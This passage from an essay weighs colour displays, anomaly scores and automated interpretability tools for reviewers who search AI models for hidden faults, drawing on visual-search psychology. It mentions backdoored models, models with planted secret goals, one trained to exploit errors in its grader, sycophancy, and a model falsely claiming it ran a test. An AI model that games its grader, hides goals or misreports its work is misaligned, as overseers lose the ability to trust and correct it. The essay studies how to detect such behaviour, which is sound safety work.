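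Hue and orientation would be a better pair. A reviewer could read the two scores separately if the designer kept hue for the deception score and put a short line under each word, tilted according to the second score. *Conjunction Search Revisited* (Treisman and Sato, 1990) found that search for a conjunction can be fast, and sometimes hardly affected by the number of items, if the values of colour, size, orientation or motion are very distinct. Search speed was closely related to how easily groups of the different items separated visually, so a designer could test a pair of channels by filling two regions with the two kinds of mark and seeing whether the boundary is obvious. Intermediate scores would still produce intermediate colours and tilts, which are harder to tell apart.

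If all that matters is whether the probes disagree, neither pair is ideal. Software could subtract one standardised score from the other and colour each word by the size of the gap. Both anomalies in the table would then have the same strong colour and both normal cases a weak one.

### Why not just sound an alarm?

One objection to the colour display is that if a number is good enough to make an anomaly pop out, a program can compare it with a threshold and raise an alarm. Showing the number in colour would then add only the chance that a person overlooks the anomaly. People missed a third of the dots that were only 10 steps brighter than the rest, but a program would have found the brightest dot every time. Some systems already work without a viewer. The one in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* combines the distances from all layers into one score and declines to answer when the score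 passes a threshold.

One reply is that nobody knows where to put the threshold. AUROC measures only how well a score ranks cases, so even a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 doesn't come with a threshold. Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing one that flags, say, 5 percent of trusted inputs. If 30 inputs in 10,000 were faulty, that threshold would flag about 500 normal inputs as well as any faulty ones it caught. The right threshold can also change with the inputs. In EleutherAI's plots of the population questions, the activations for normal hard questions lay well away from those for normal easy ones, so a threshold set on easy questions could flag hard ones just because they are hard.

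A display has this problem too, because its colour scale has to start turning red at some score. But it lets the reviewer see whether a score is just over the threshold or far above it, and whether neighbouring scores are also high. Keenan and colleagues propose a detector that uses little compute and has a low threshold, followed by one that uses more compute to check what the first flags. A reviewer with a good display could make a similar second check.

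The need to judge context is a better reason to involve a person. A deception probe might score highly on a character's lie in a story the user asked for, and just as highly on the model's false statement about whether it had run a test. An alarm based on the score alone would treat both the same. A reviewer who saw the coloured words in place could tell them apart, but would have to read the passage, which takes longer than a glance.

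The last reply is that a person may notice a cluster of weak signals, none of which would trigger an alarm on its own. EleutherAI saw something like this on one map of the population questions, where the anomalous cases formed a distinct double spike. The researchers were surprised that a detector based on each point's neighbourhood didn't do better. But they already knew which points were anomalous. Other maps from the same project had clear clusters that matched none of the differences they were tracking, so a reviewer who didn't know which points were anomalous might have investigated the wrong clusters.

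Software can exploit clusters too. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that methods that examine a batch of cases together detect anomalies better than those that examine one at a time. Keenan and colleagues mapped inputs, placing them close together if the model's errors on them rise and fall together, and had a program score each input by its nearest neighbours. On a standard set of image-model backdoors, this raised their average effectiveness rating from 0.93 to 0.97 out of 1. A person's advantage is therefore limited to patterns that nobody has thought to program software to find, and no one has measured how often reviewers would find those.

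A display of computed scores also can't show an anomaly that none of the scores measures. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that classifiers trained on known harms generalised poorly to unfamiliar failures, and that detectors of unusual inputs caught some that the classifiers missed. Combining the two worked better than enlarging the classifiers. A designer who shows probe scores should therefore also include a measure of distance from normal, though the display could still miss anomalies. On Llama's population questions, Johnston and colleagues' best result was 0.58, even though the model had learned the faulty rule. If a display had coloured the answers by that score, the faulty ones would have looked much like the correct ones, and a reviewer could easily have taken the lack of red to mean that nothing was wrong.

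## The case for giving the search to software

When a display colours tokens by an anomaly score, the reviewer only has to notice the red ones. Another view is that software should take over this step too, inspecting every unit and connection in a model and returning only a few cases for people to judge.

The main argument for using software is that it saves time. Patel and colleagues estimate that a researcher needs one to two hours to fully annotate one attribution graph. Their program, which uses the language model GPT-5 mini, annotates a heavily pruned graph for about five cents. They ran it on 1,000 graphs, which would cost about $50 at that price. Fully annotating that many by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. A second language model then rated how interesting the graphs were, and the researchers used the ratings to choose ten to review themselves.

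They found two of the ten interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, had continued the words "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Many of the model's active features related to rivers, although the text never mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", so it had apparently represented the river before naming it. This behavior isn't a fault, and the trial didn't test whether the software would pick out a faulty graph among normal ones.

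### How software labels and groups nodes

Patel and colleagues' program labels the nodes of an attribution graph and then groups them. For each model feature, GPT-5 mini gets five passages in which the feature is active, along with the tokens it makes most and least likely, and writes a short description. It then sorts the descriptions of the 50 most influential features into named groups. It handles the rest in batches of 50, adding each feature to an existing group, starting a new group for it or leaving it ungrouped. Finally, it merges groups that mean the same thing and drops any that seem irrelevant to the prompt.

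The researchers compared the program's groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model received a description of a group and had to pick which of ten model features belonged to it. It picked correctly 81 percent of the time for the program's groups, when the program used the top 50 features, and 67 percent of the time for the human groups. On a similar test with passages of text, both kinds of group scored 82 percent. These scores show that the groups are coherent, but a coherent group can still misrepresent what the model being studied does.

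A stronger test used 100 questions with a hidden middle step. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The program found a group for the middle step in 97 of the 100 graphs. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activations made the answer more likely. The program did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about. It also ignores how the features influence one another, so it would have trouble noticing an arrow that shouldn't be there.

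Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, do use these influences. They compute two profiles for each unit: how much each token of the prompt contributed to its activation, and how much the unit raised or lowered the score of each candidate next token. If the unit's activation is m and the score of token j is yⱼ, the unit's contribution to that token is

m · ∂yⱼ/∂m

or, in words, the activation multiplied by how sensitive the score is to it. ADAG clusters units with similar profiles. One language model then describes each cluster, and another tries to predict the profiles from the description alone. The closer the prediction, the better the description.

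For eight groups from the Dallas graph, the correlation between predicted and actual input profiles averaged 0.78 when a human expert wrote the descriptions and 0.77 when a language model did. For output profiles, the averages were 0.65 for the expert and 0.81 for the model. However, the model had an advantage because its figures are for the best of 20 attempts at each description.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group model features by fixed rules, so that a person can trace every decision. Their probes are short test prompts, not classifiers. On the Dallas prompt, one feature seemed to respond to the word "is". On the test prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", consistently just before "capital", so the rules label it as a feature that promotes "capital".

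To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed those for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model's answer switched to the second state's capital. For each swap, they tried several combinations of groups and several strengths, and counted the best result. When the second state was Texas, the answer switched to Austin for 40 of the other 49 states with the software's Texas groups and for 38 with human-made ones. Random features never worked. This is only a partial comparison with human work, because the groups for the starting state came from the software both times. The next table gives the results for four kinds of question.

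| Question | Swaps tested | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the artist behind a painting | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The method works far less well for questions about paintings than for questions about books, even though both have the same two-step form. In all of these tests, the researchers could also tell whether the software had found the right steps because they knew which ones to expect, which nobody knows for an unknown fault.

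### Asking questions about activations

Other tools skip the graph and describe activations in sentences. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" and put placeholder tokens in front of it. At each placeholder, they add a list of activations v from the model under study to the oracle's own activations h, after scaling v to the same length:

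h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle learns from about a million examples, including questions about the instructions a model has received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after a given point.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. One set of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, it scored 59 percent against 52 percent. According to a summary by Anthropic, oracles were the best or joint best method on three of four tasks. The exception was the coded-instructions task, because clever prompting could get those models to reveal the secret themselves.

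In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) got much worse results from oracles on an ordinary reasoning model. About half of the answers were too vague to be useful, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". Others were plainly wrong. While the model was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle answered that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid. When asked which number the model was about to give for an arithmetic problem, the oracle gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whatever the problem was.

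In one test that isolated the cause particularly well, researchers gave the model a complete puzzle in one run and a puzzle missing essential information in another, then took activations from the same neutral words in both. An oracle that detected the model's confusion should have given different answers for the two runs, but it gave the same one in 53 of 54 cases. Its training rewards it for reconstructing nearby text, so it may have done that here instead of detecting anything about the model's reasoning. This also casts doubt on correct answers, because an oracle could often get them from the words around the activations.

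Jakkli and colleagues also tested whether an oracle could tell if the model had changed its answer to please the user. The oracle's AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.60, close to guessing, while a probe reached 0.77, although they tested the probe on its own training data. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reply in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that such results come largely from oracles answering "No" by default. On a similar task, they found an accuracy of 0.50 when they counted answers, but an AUROC of 0.83 when they measured how strongly the oracle favored "Yes" over "No". The default "No" may not explain Jakkli and colleagues' result, which was already an AUROC.

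Bauer and colleagues also trained better oracles, which raised the score on their own tests from 0.244 to 0.435, adjusted for guessing. They still report frequent false answers, but suggest asking the same question ten times and keeping only answers that appear at least eight times. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 47 to 94 percent but left the reviewer without an answer in four cases out of five. Accuracy can also depend on which layer the activations come from. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3.6-27B in which accuracy was 41 percent with activations from three-quarters of the way through the model and 6 percent with activations from halfway.

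### Explanations without questions

An activation oracle answers only the questions that somebody thinks to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that avoids this limit. It works like a sparse autoencoder, but its middle step is a few paragraphs of English instead of a list of numbers. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, turns the activations h into a text z. A second copy, the reconstructor, uses only z to produce ĥ, an estimate of h. Training minimizes the average error ‖h − ĥ‖². The autoencoders for Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average and 1 means perfect recovery.

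The explanations have helped trace real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw references to that language in the explanations long before the model wrote any of it. They suspected a fault in the training data, and found examples where the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

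*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) also reports a test with a planted fault, in which an AI agent audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. Without access to the training data, the agent identified the hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of runs when it had the explanations, and in under 3 percent when it didn't, even with other interpretability tools. The explanations clearly helped, but the agent still failed in at least 85 percent of runs.

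The tool also requires too much compute to inspect everything. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation list it explains, so explaining every token in a 10,000-token transcript would produce some five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider such full coverage impractical beyond roughly that length. An anomaly score that takes little compute could choose which tokens to explain, but the search would then miss any anomalies the score failed to flag.

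In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce the computation needed by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and explaining the average. This helped when a model had made up facts throughout a passage, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the passage. Averaging made secret words harder to recover because the information about them was concentrated in one place.

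### Giving the pictures to an AI

Software could also inspect the same displays in the reviewer's place. Multimodal models accept images as well as text, and they don't need eye movements to search a screen. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, tested whether this frees them from human limits. They showed 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models the same images of 4 to 256 objects, and asked whether one of the objects was a plain yellow square or, in 3D scenes, a yellow cube.

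When colour alone set the target apart, the models made errors on fewer than 5 percent of images, however many objects the images contained. When the other objects were a mixture of yellow circles, blue squares and blue circles, the models' error rate rose to between 40 and 50 percent in large displays, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Across the 18 conditions, the models' error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with people's.

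People found the search easier with blue circles in the mixture than without them, probably because they could ignore everything blue and had fewer yellow objects left to check. The models lacked this shortcut and did worse when the blue circles were included. They also answered without reasoning first, so they couldn't take longer over a difficult image, and they tended to default to one answer. In the hardest 3D search they missed up to 79 percent of the targets, and in a simpler conjunction search they reported a target in more than half of the largest displays that had none.

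Models that reason before answering can reason for longer about a hard image. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, used the number of reasoning tokens as a stand-in for search time. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked for a red T among black Ts, the number hardly changed with the size of the display. When it looked for a red T among red Ls and black Ts, it used about five more tokens for each added letter, much as people take longer when there are more letters to search. It still answered correctly on 98 percent of displays with 32 letters, while two older models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, did little better than guessing.

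Stronger models have weaknesses of their own. In the data on people that Wick used for comparison, each extra letter added 9.2 milliseconds when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, using 5.0 extra tokens per letter when the target was present and 2.9 when it was absent. It may stop early once it leans towards "no", which would be a problem in a reviewer that mostly sees normal displays. On a harder search for a black T among black Ls, however, it reasoned more when the target was absent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 hardly reasoned at all on these tasks, so its token counts reveal little about how it searched. It was right only 51 times out of 100 when asked to confirm that a display of vertical bars contained no tilted one, although a person would notice a tilted bar immediately.

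There is also little reason to give software a picture, because it can read the exact activation values directly. An AI that looks at a heat map gets only the detail that the colour scale preserves.

### What an explanation can hide

The main objection to labels and explanations is that a person who reads them is checking a text, not the model. If the text is wrong but sounds sensible, the reviewer may have no reason to doubt it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the training of these autoencoders doesn't prevent this, because it rewards a text for carrying enough information to identify the activations, and a text can do that while describing them wrongly.

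Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example that fits this argument. For a passage about Korean historical records, the explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The claim was false but related to the right subject. The researchers also deleted claims from explanations one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction most on average, but deleting false claims related to the passage harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones, so the reconstructor evidently uses some false claims.

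More training doesn't reliably remove false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant, while Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased under the standard method. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by using a language model as a judge near the end of training, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. The judge could check only claims about the text, but a reviewer needs to know whether claims about the model's reasoning are true.

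Even a true explanation may include an inference that the software made and the model didn't. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several clues that a user is Irish without ever drawing that conclusion. An oracle could put the clues together and report that the model believes the user is Irish. A reviewer checking whether the model had profiled its users would then wrongly conclude that it had.

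### Checking an explanation by changing the model

The best reply to these objections is that people can test an explanation by intervening in the model. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the explanation of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, changed related words too, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's own activations, and about half the time the couplet ended with the new rhyme. The failures don't prove the explanation was wrong, because the model may also have stored the plan at other layers or tokens.

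Interventions can also expose a misleading label. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes led Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous medical advice. ADAG labelled one cluster of units "medication safety deflection". When the researchers switched that cluster off, the rate of dangerous answers fell from 28 percent to zero, though a reviewer who trusted the label would have expected it to rise.

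But interventions can test only what the software reports. Patel and colleagues' program grouped about 208 of roughly 585 features per graph, and Birardi and Paulo's grouped 458 of the 1,182 in the Dallas graph. A feature that fits no familiar concept may well be left out, even though it could be the one a reviewer needs to see to find an unknown fault. Software can also leave out whole graphs. In the Wikipedia trial, it passed over 990 of the 1,000, and the researchers don't report how many of those a person would have found interesting.

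One remedy is for people to check a random sample of what the software rejects. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 of the 990 graphs and finds no faults. If a share p of the rejected graphs were faulty, the chance of this happening would be about

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds 3 percent. The reviewer could then be fairly confident that no more than about 30 faulty graphs remained, but at one to two hours per graph, the check would take 100 to 200 hours.

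## Whether searches really divide into pop-out and conjunction search

Counting the properties that distinguish an anomaly is a poor way to predict how quickly a reviewer will find it. Treisman and Gelade divided searches into feature search and conjunction search in 1980. They held that a target with one odd property pops out, while a target with an odd combination of two takes time to find. The case for spotting anomalies at a glance and the case for slow search both rely on this division. But later experiments showed that people find many conjunctions quickly and some single properties slowly, and psychologists still disagree about why.

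### How visual features steer attention

Wolfe, Cave and Franzel (1989), in *Guided Search*, asked people to look for conjunctions of colour with shape, orientation or size. For many people with no practice, search times rose too little as items were added for them to have been checking the items one by one. The researchers proposed that simple features guide where attention goes first.

Suppose someone is looking for a red vertical line among red horizontal and blue vertical ones. In Guided Search, each line gets a point for being red and a point for being vertical, so the target scores 2 and the others score 1. Attention goes to the line with the highest score. If the scores were exact, it would go straight to the target every time, and the search slope would be zero. In this model, slopes are above zero because noise in the scores sometimes puts another line ahead of the target.

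Knowing the target's colour shows how this changes a slope. Suppose that a person is looking for a T among Ls, and that each letter adds s milliseconds when the T could be any colour. If the person knows that the T is green, and a share p of the N letters are green, then

response time ≈ a + s·p·N

where a is the time that everything else takes. With 40 letters and s = 30, the search itself takes 1,200 milliseconds when the colour is unknown. If half the letters are green, it takes 600, and the slope falls from 30 milliseconds per letter to 15. If the T is the only green letter, p is 1/N, so the number of letters no longer matters and the T pops out. Wolfe (2016), in *Visual Search Revived*, points out that a zero slope of this kind wouldn't mean that people had begun to read all the letters at once. They would still read one letter at a time, but the first would be the right one.

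Wolfe reviewed many years of searches from his laboratory and found that the slopes formed a continuum, with no meaningful break between pop-out and slow search. He therefore describes searches as more or less efficient instead of sorting them into types.

People don't always use a target's colour to narrow their search, even when they know it. Egeth, Virzi and Garbart (1984) told people to attend only to the target's colour, which only three letters in each display had, and search took about as long among 25 letters as among 5. Pashler (1987), in *Detecting conjunctions of color and form*, gave no such instruction and found that search time depended mainly on the total number of letters. A reviewer may therefore need to be told which colour to look at, even if the display's legend makes it obvious.

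### Conjunctions of colour and size

CircuitKIT's choice of colour for a node's type and size for its score turns out to be a fortunate one. When Treisman and Sato tested six pairs of properties with bright, very distinct bars, colour with size was the easiest. Each extra bar added 6.8 milliseconds when the target was present and 8.0 when it was absent. For a diagram of 300 nodes, their fitted lines give

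target present: 432 + 6.8 × 300 ≈ 2,500 milliseconds

target absent: 487 + 8.0 × 300 ≈ 2,900 milliseconds

The same calculation with the 1980 figures for the green T gave 9.0 and 20.5 seconds. The new estimates extrapolate even further, because the largest displays had only 16 bars. The bars also came in just two sizes, whereas the nodes of a real circuit come in many.

Treisman and Sato estimated the time that people spent on each item for the six pairs of properties. They found that they could predict it for every pair by adding a fixed time for each property: 6.5 milliseconds for size, 7.5 for colour, 15.0 for motion and 21.5 for orientation. For colour with orientation, the sum is 29.0 milliseconds, and the measured time was 29.5. So if a display shows one probe's score by hue and another's by a short line under the word, it may be better to vary the line's length than its tilt.

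Smoothly varying marks are a more realistic test. Utochkin, Khvostov and Wolfe (2020), in *Categorical grouping is not required for guided conjunction search*, asked 12 people to find, for example, a steep red line among lines that were bluer the steeper they were. In some displays, the other lines were all either steep and blue or flat and red. In others, they ranged across eight tilts and eight hues, with purple diagonal lines in the middle. When a target was present, search time rose by 9 to 14 milliseconds for each added line, and the smooth variation made little difference. When people looked for a long line of a known tilt, search time rose by 5 milliseconds or less per added line.

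Finding a joint anomaly is a similar problem. If a display shows one activation by the hue of a dot and the other by its size, most dots will follow a rule and the anomaly will break it. The 1980 division suggests that finding the anomaly will be slow. The results from Utochkin and colleagues suggest that it could be fairly quick, at least for the pair 1.5 and −1.5, which lies near opposite ends of the two scales. A pair such as 1.5 and 0 would be harder to find, because the dot would be medium-sized. The lines in the experiment also followed their rule exactly, while two activations with a correlation of 0.9 follow theirs only approximately.

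### Three properties can be easier than two

Wolfe, Cave and Franzel found that people spotted targets with a particular colour, size and shape more easily than targets with only two such properties, and sometimes the number of items made no difference. If conjunction searches were slow because people have to combine features, a third feature should have made them slower.

A target defined by three properties can be easier to find than one defined by two, if each item is scored by how many of the target's properties it has. With two properties, the target scores 2 and an ordinary item that shares one of them scores 1. With three, the target scores 3, and if ordinary items still share only one property, noise is less likely to put one of them ahead. If they share two, the scores are 2 and 3, and the gap is no wider than before. Adding a third visual channel therefore helps only if it widens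 the gap in score between the target and the ordinary marks.

People also have to know what the target looks like, because otherwise they have no description to add up matches to. Treisman and Sato tested this with bars that differed in size, colour and tilt. The two kinds of ordinary bar stayed the same, and recombining their properties gave six possible targets. When people knew which target to expect, each bar added 7.4 milliseconds to the search time if the target was present and 11.8 if it was absent. When it could be any of the six, the figures rose to 24.2 and 60.9. People also missed 10 percent of the unknown targets, against 3 percent of the known ones.

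The participants had seen the ordinary bars hundreds of times, and could in principle have looked for anything else. Treisman and Sato conclude that participants couldn't filter out the familiar combinations directly, and instead looked for one possible target after another. A reviewer who has learned what normal nodes look like may likewise be unable to filter them out, and have to look for one kind of anomaly at a time.

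Knowing part of the target's description helps, but less than knowing all of it. When Utochkin and colleagues told people the target's colour but let its tilt change from trial to trial, the slopes stayed about the same, but people took longer overall if the colours or tilts varied smoothly. In two of the four versions, they also reported a target in 8 percent of the displays that had none, compared with 2 percent when they knew both properties.

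### Similarity to the target and among the other items

John Duncan and Glyn Humphreys argued instead in 1989 that search gets slower as the target becomes more similar to the other items, and as the other items become less similar to one another. Similar items form groups, and people can dismiss a whole group together. This account does not use the number of features that define the target to explain search speed.

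The green T is hard to find among brown Ts and green Xs because every other letter shares its colour or its shape, and because the brown Ts and green Xs share neither with each other. The blue letter stands out, even though the other letters vary, because none of them is blue. Treisman and Gelade's medium ellipse was slow to find for the same reasons as the green T, although it differed from the others only in size.

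*Visual Search* (Wolfe, 2020) gives two further examples, both involving orientation. An upright line doesn't pop out among lines tilted by 5 degrees, although people can tell the two apart if they look closely. An upright line is also slow to find when half the other lines tilt 20 degrees to the left and half tilt 20 degrees to the right. The difference in angle is larger, but the target's orientation lies between those of the two groups. Search is efficient when a single boundary can separate the target from everything else.

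Variety among the ordinary items slows search less if it is gradual. Utochkin and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people looked for a line leaning to the left. Adding a second and then a third distinct tilt to the other lines slowed the search. But when the other lines covered the same range in steps of 5 degrees, the search became faster again, probably because those lines now looked like one varied group instead of several. An anomaly may therefore be easier to spot in a heat map whose ordinary cells shade smoothly from white to blue than in one whose ordinary cells are three separate blues.

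Some differences are obvious once a person attends to them but don't attract attention. Wolfe's example is searching for a patch of plastic among patches of stone. People recognise either material in a fraction of a second, yet each extra patch added 35 milliseconds to the search time when the plastic was present and 81 when it was absent, even though the screen never showed more than four patches. Only one or two dozen properties seem able to steer attention. The list of these properties that chart designers inherited is probably too long, since Treisman and Sato report that tests of intersecting lines found no sign of quick search.

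### Searching in clumps, and getting better with practice

Part of the original evidence for one-by-one search was that each added item slowed responses about twice as much when there was no target as when there was one. Pashler noticed that earlier experimenters had used few small displays, so he tested displays of 2, 4 and 8 letters. Sixteen students looked for a green T among green Os and red Ts. Each added letter slowed responses by 13.1 milliseconds when the target was present and 13.9 when it was absent. When he used displays of up to 24 letters, he found the two-to-one ratio again, but only above 8 letters.

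One possibility was that people checked every letter in a small display even after finding the target. To test this, Pashler put two targets in some of the displays. Someone who always checks everything would gain almost nothing from a second target, but people answered 33 milliseconds faster with 4 letters and 49 milliseconds faster with 8. He proposed that they search a clump of up to about eight letters at once and then move to the next clump. In one experiment, an extra clump with no target in it cost

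76 + 8 × 15 ≈ 196 milliseconds

where 76 is the time to move on and 15 is the time added by each letter. The model predicted 926 milliseconds for rejecting 16 letters and 1,122 for rejecting 24, and the measured times were 938 and 1,140. Pashler warns that the clump size of eight is arbitrary. *How serial is serial processing in vision?* (1989) supports the general idea, with clumps of six to sixteen items that each took 50 to 150 milliseconds. At 196 milliseconds for every eight nodes, a reviewer could reject a 300-node diagram in about 8 seconds, instead of the 12 to 28 seconds that the 1980 conjunction searches suggest.

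Practice also made conjunction searches faster. In the first 80 trials of one of Pashler's experiments, each extra letter added 18.5 milliseconds to the search when a target was present and 33.2 when it was absent. Over the next 720 trials, the averages fell to 12.6 and 24.3. The strongest result is Steinman's from 1987, cited by Treisman and Sato. After extended practice, people could find some conjunctions of orientation and a slight misalignment between two lines in about the same time however many items were shown. The two people whom Treisman and Gelade trained never reached that point, so how much practice helps seems to depend on which features are combined.

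All these people practised on targets that stayed the same. Wolfe describes two kinds of learning that need less than that. People find an odd colour faster if the previous target had the same colour, even when the search is already very easy. They also learn where the target appears in a random arrangement they have seen before, largely without realising it. Reviewers would benefit from both if a designer used one colour for every anomaly and kept each layer in the same place on the screen. The second kind helps only with faults that recur in the same place, and could draw attention away from a fault somewhere new.

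### Is the limit in attention or in the corner of the eye?

Guided Search changed Treisman's theory but kept its central idea that attention selects items for closer processing. In *Visual Attention in Crisis*, Rosenholtz argues that psychologists have often measured something other than attention. In her account, vision away from the point of gaze keeps only a summary of each region, such as which colours and orientations it contains and how they tend to occur together. The regions overlap and grow in proportion to their distance from the point of gaze.

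Her laboratory built a model that computes such summaries and then generates new images with the same summary as the original. If the original patch has one tilted line among upright ones, the new images show a tilted line too, and they show none if the patch has none, so the summary is enough to find the target. For a conjunction search, the model took a patch with no white vertical line and produced an image that contained one. It also produced an image without a clear T from a patch with a T among Ls, and an image with several Ts from a patch that had none. In these two searches, people who have only the summary can't tell whether the target is there, and have to move their eyes closer to the patch.

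Limits on peripheral vision can explain the results that led to feature integration theory in 1980, without assuming that people need attention to bind features together. They can also explain some results that the theory handles badly, such as how easily people find a cube lit from one side among cubes lit from another. Zhang, Rosenholtz and two colleagues compared ten search tasks in 2015 and found that these limits accounted for 75 percent of the variation in difficulty between tasks.

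Rosenholtz concludes that the science of visual attention is in crisis, because researchers keep adding new types of attention to explain awkward findings and different methods give different answers about which tasks need it. She also rejects the idea that pop-out is automatic, because whether people notice a conspicuous item depends on how hard their other tasks are. A reviewer busy reading labels may miss a mark that would otherwise be obvious.

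Wolfe replied in November 2025, agreeing that psychologists have used the word "attention" too freely and often without a clear definition. But he maintained that any plausible model of visual search must include selective attention. He also pointed to similar limits at the centre of gaze, where a coarse summary can't be the cause. Rosenholtz accepts that there is still some limit on what people can do at once. However, she doubts that the feeling of checking items one by one is good evidence of how search works, because items that people process at the same time could still reach awareness at different moments.

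Kristjánsson and Chetverikov (2025), in *Attention is doing just fine! Just don’t take it too seriously*, deny that there is a crisis. They think a fairly loose concept of attention has been useful for research, and that insisting on a single definition can mislead researchers. But Kristjánsson doesn't defend the old division. In 2015 he argued that researchers should reconsider their reliance on slopes, because he got different slopes for the same search when people pressed a key only if they saw the target. Wolfe answered that in that version errors had risen more steeply with the number of items, so people had probably traded accuracy for speed.

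Rosenholtz has the better explanation of why dense displays are hard to search, but Wolfe's objection about the centre of gaze shows that it is incomplete. For a designer, the difference between the two accounts matters most when a display is dense.

### Two predictions for a dense heat map

A heat map could show each of Gemma's 3,584 activations for one token as a cell. Neither side developed its account using heat maps, so predictions about this one are inferences.

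If one cell is vivid red and all the others are pale blue, both accounts predict that a reviewer will find the red cell quickly. A dense display may even help. Wolfe notes that search times for an odd colour sometimes fall as the number of items rises, because the target's contrasting neighbours are then closer to it.

The predictions differ for a joint anomaly, such as a fairly red cell and a fairly blue one that normally match. About 480 cells would be at least as strongly coloured, about half of them red. Guided Search predicts that the reviewer can ignore the blue and pale cells and check roughly 240 red ones. If each check takes one eye movement, at three or four a second, the search would take 60 to 80 seconds. The reviewer would still have to compare each red cell with its partner. Combining the two colours into one target wouldn't help much, because Wolfe and colleagues found that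 people are poor at searching for two colours together.

Even the first step is doubtful on Rosenholtz's account. Away from the point of gaze, the reviewer would have only a summary of how much red and blue each region contains, and one mismatched pair among hundreds of cells would hardly change that summary. The reviewer could pick out individual red cells only near the point of gaze. If every cell needed its own eye movement, searching the whole map would take 15 to 20 minutes.

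Widening the gaps between cells would test the two accounts. Guided Search gives little reason to expect an improvement if the cells are already large enough to see, but Rosenholtz's account predicts a large improvement if each region then contains fewer cells. Enlarging the whole map wouldn't work as a test, because the cells would be further apart but also further from the point of gaze, where the regions are larger. When Treisman and Sato spread their bars over a wider area in this way, the slope rose only slightly, from 9.9 to 11.7 milliseconds per bar, which fits both accounts.

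### Choosing marks by contrast instead of by count

Designers can proceed before this dispute is settled. The next table lists searches that involve one, two or three properties, and the number of properties barely predicts how much search time each extra item adds.

| Target | Properties that define it | Slope with target present (ms per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Bar of a different colour (Treisman and Sato) | 1 | 0.8 |
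| Long line of a known tilt (Utochkin and colleagues) | 2 | 0 to 5 |
| Bar of a known colour and size (Treisman and Sato) | 2 | 6.8 |
| Bar of a known colour, size and tilt (Treisman and Sato) | 3 | 7.4 |
| Green T among green Xs and brown Ts (Treisman and Gelade) | 2 | 28.7 |
| Plastic among stone (Wolfe) | 1 | 35 |

In the quick searches, the target also contrasts strongly with the items around it, those items are uniform or vary by a simple rule, and people know what they are looking for. A designer could therefore make a large MLP node easy to find in a circuit diagram by giving the two types of node very different colours, making large nodes much larger than ordinary ones, and telling the reviewer to look for a large orange node.

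The instruction about what to look for is the hardest part to provide, because a reviewer checking for unfamiliar faults can't know in advance what the odd node will look like. Computing an anomaly score first and marking the anomalous nodes in red solves this problem for any fault that the score detects, because the reviewer is always looking for the same red mark.

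## Whether people notice anomalies they were not told to look for

In most of the fast searches described so far, people knew what they were looking for, but a reviewer checking for unfamiliar faults doesn't, and may not know whether there is anything to find.

### Looking for the odd one out

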